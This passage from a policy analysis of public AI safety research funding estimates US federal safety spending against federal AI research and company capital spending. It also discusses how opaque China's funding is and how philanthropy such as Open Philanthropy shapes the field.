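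The Wilson Center's written analysis gives no separate status for the three recommendations on interpretability, control and robustness, but other records give some indication. AI Forge at least partly carries out the first recommendation, which was for a DARPA-led programme. The second depends on the missing strategic plan, and the status of the third, which was for a hackathon, is unclear.

The auditors found more progress on evaluations. CAISI has published assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It has also published a preliminary assessment, with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The public record doesn't yet show how other agencies use the results. The auditors found less progress on biosecurity, with no new government-wide system for enforcing the screening of synthetic DNA orders and no new way for suppliers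 to warn each other about suspicious customers.

### What is visible in China

Chinese public documents give more detail about research topics than about funding. The National Natural Science Foundation's programme on explainable AI covers more than safety, so its full budget would be only an upper limit on its safety spending.

Safety spending is also hard to separate from other spending in laboratory budgets. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops and tests models, and can use the same staff and computers for both. The members of China's AI safety network presumably pay for most of their safety work from their own budgets, and some have many other duties.

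China publishes no equivalent of the American table of AI research spending by agency. Outsiders can't tell how much its central government spends on AI safety research, let alone how much the provinces and armed forces add. Any claim about which country spends more on AI safety research is therefore a guess.

Chinese scientists usually acknowledge their grants in their papers, so a researcher could partly check this by collecting Chinese papers on deception or loss of control and counting how often each funder appears. The counts would show who pays for the work and whether the number of grants rose after the 2026 Five-Year Plan, but not how large the grants were.

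### The American sums in scale

A rough calculation for 2026 is possible for the United States. It rests on these assumptions:

- CAISI's entire budget of about $11 million counts as safety research, which is generous.
- AI Forge's $40 million is either spread evenly over four years or all spent in one.
- No other programme counts. The $7.5 million university project would add only $1.5 million a year.
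- Total federal AI research is either the 2025 estimate of $4.2 billion or the 2026 request of $2.8 billion.
- Company capital spending is $400 billion a year, a round figure for what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent in 2025.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable federal safety research | $21 million | $51 million |
| Share of federal AI research | 0.5% | 1.8% |
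| Share of company capital spending | 0.005% | 0.013% |

Even on the higher estimate, the government spends about 13 cents on identifiable safety research for every $1,000 that the four companies spend on capital projects. This comparison shows the gap in resources but isn't a fair measure of neglect, because capital spending pays for data centres and chips rather than researchers' salaries. Companies also run some of their own safety experiments on the same chips.

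The share of public AI research money that goes to safety is a better test of government priorities. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A third of the federal total would be between $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion, or 18 to 67 times the funding for the identifiable safety programmes.

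The real gap is smaller, because ordinary grants also pay for safety research that isn't labelled as such, and the proposal defines safety research broadly enough to include much work on fairness and reliability. But unlabelled research is very unlikely to close the gap. In 2025, all the AI research at NSF, DARPA and NIST came to about $1.27 billion, or 30% of the federal total, so the government would have fallen short of a third even if all of that money had gone to safety.

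A third is arguably the wrong target for this budget. Much of the federal total pays for using AI in medicine and other sciences, and a hospital study that uses AI to find tumours doesn't obviously call for half as much spending on loss of control. The higher estimate rises to 2.8% when it covers only the programmes in the 2026 request that are mainly about AI. The one-third target is also a judgement about priorities rather than an estimate of what the necessary research would cost. A funder could reasonably reject it and still think that 2.8% is too low.

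### Philanthropy as a rival explanation

Federal grants are unlikely to be the main reason AI safety research has grown. Even if NSF had made all 18 of the grants it planned under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and each had led to five conference papers in 2025, those papers would make up only 7% of the 1,282 safety papers that Silva counted at leading conferences that year.

Philanthropists were already paying for this kind of work. Transformer estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in a single year, slightly more than CAISI's implied budget for 2026. Companies have also hired many safety researchers. An increase in safety papers after each government roadmap would therefore be little evidence that the roadmaps had made a difference.

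Private money also helped pay for the government's programme. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would distribute it to researchers through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. If that was part of the planned $20 million, public money made up at most three-quarters of the total. The foundation may have persuaded NSF to enter a field it would otherwise have left alone, in which case a philanthropist influenced public research priorities more than any official roadmap did. The foundation may instead have paid for something NSF wanted to do anyway.

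Mixed funding of this kind may become more common, because in the July 2026 memorandum Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to favour projects that also attract money from companies, philanthropists and other outside funders. That could pay for more research, but it would make the government's contribution harder to identify. They also want agencies to build data systems that track both successful applicants and those who narrowly missed out. If DARPA did this for AI Forge, it could test whether the grants changed what researchers study.
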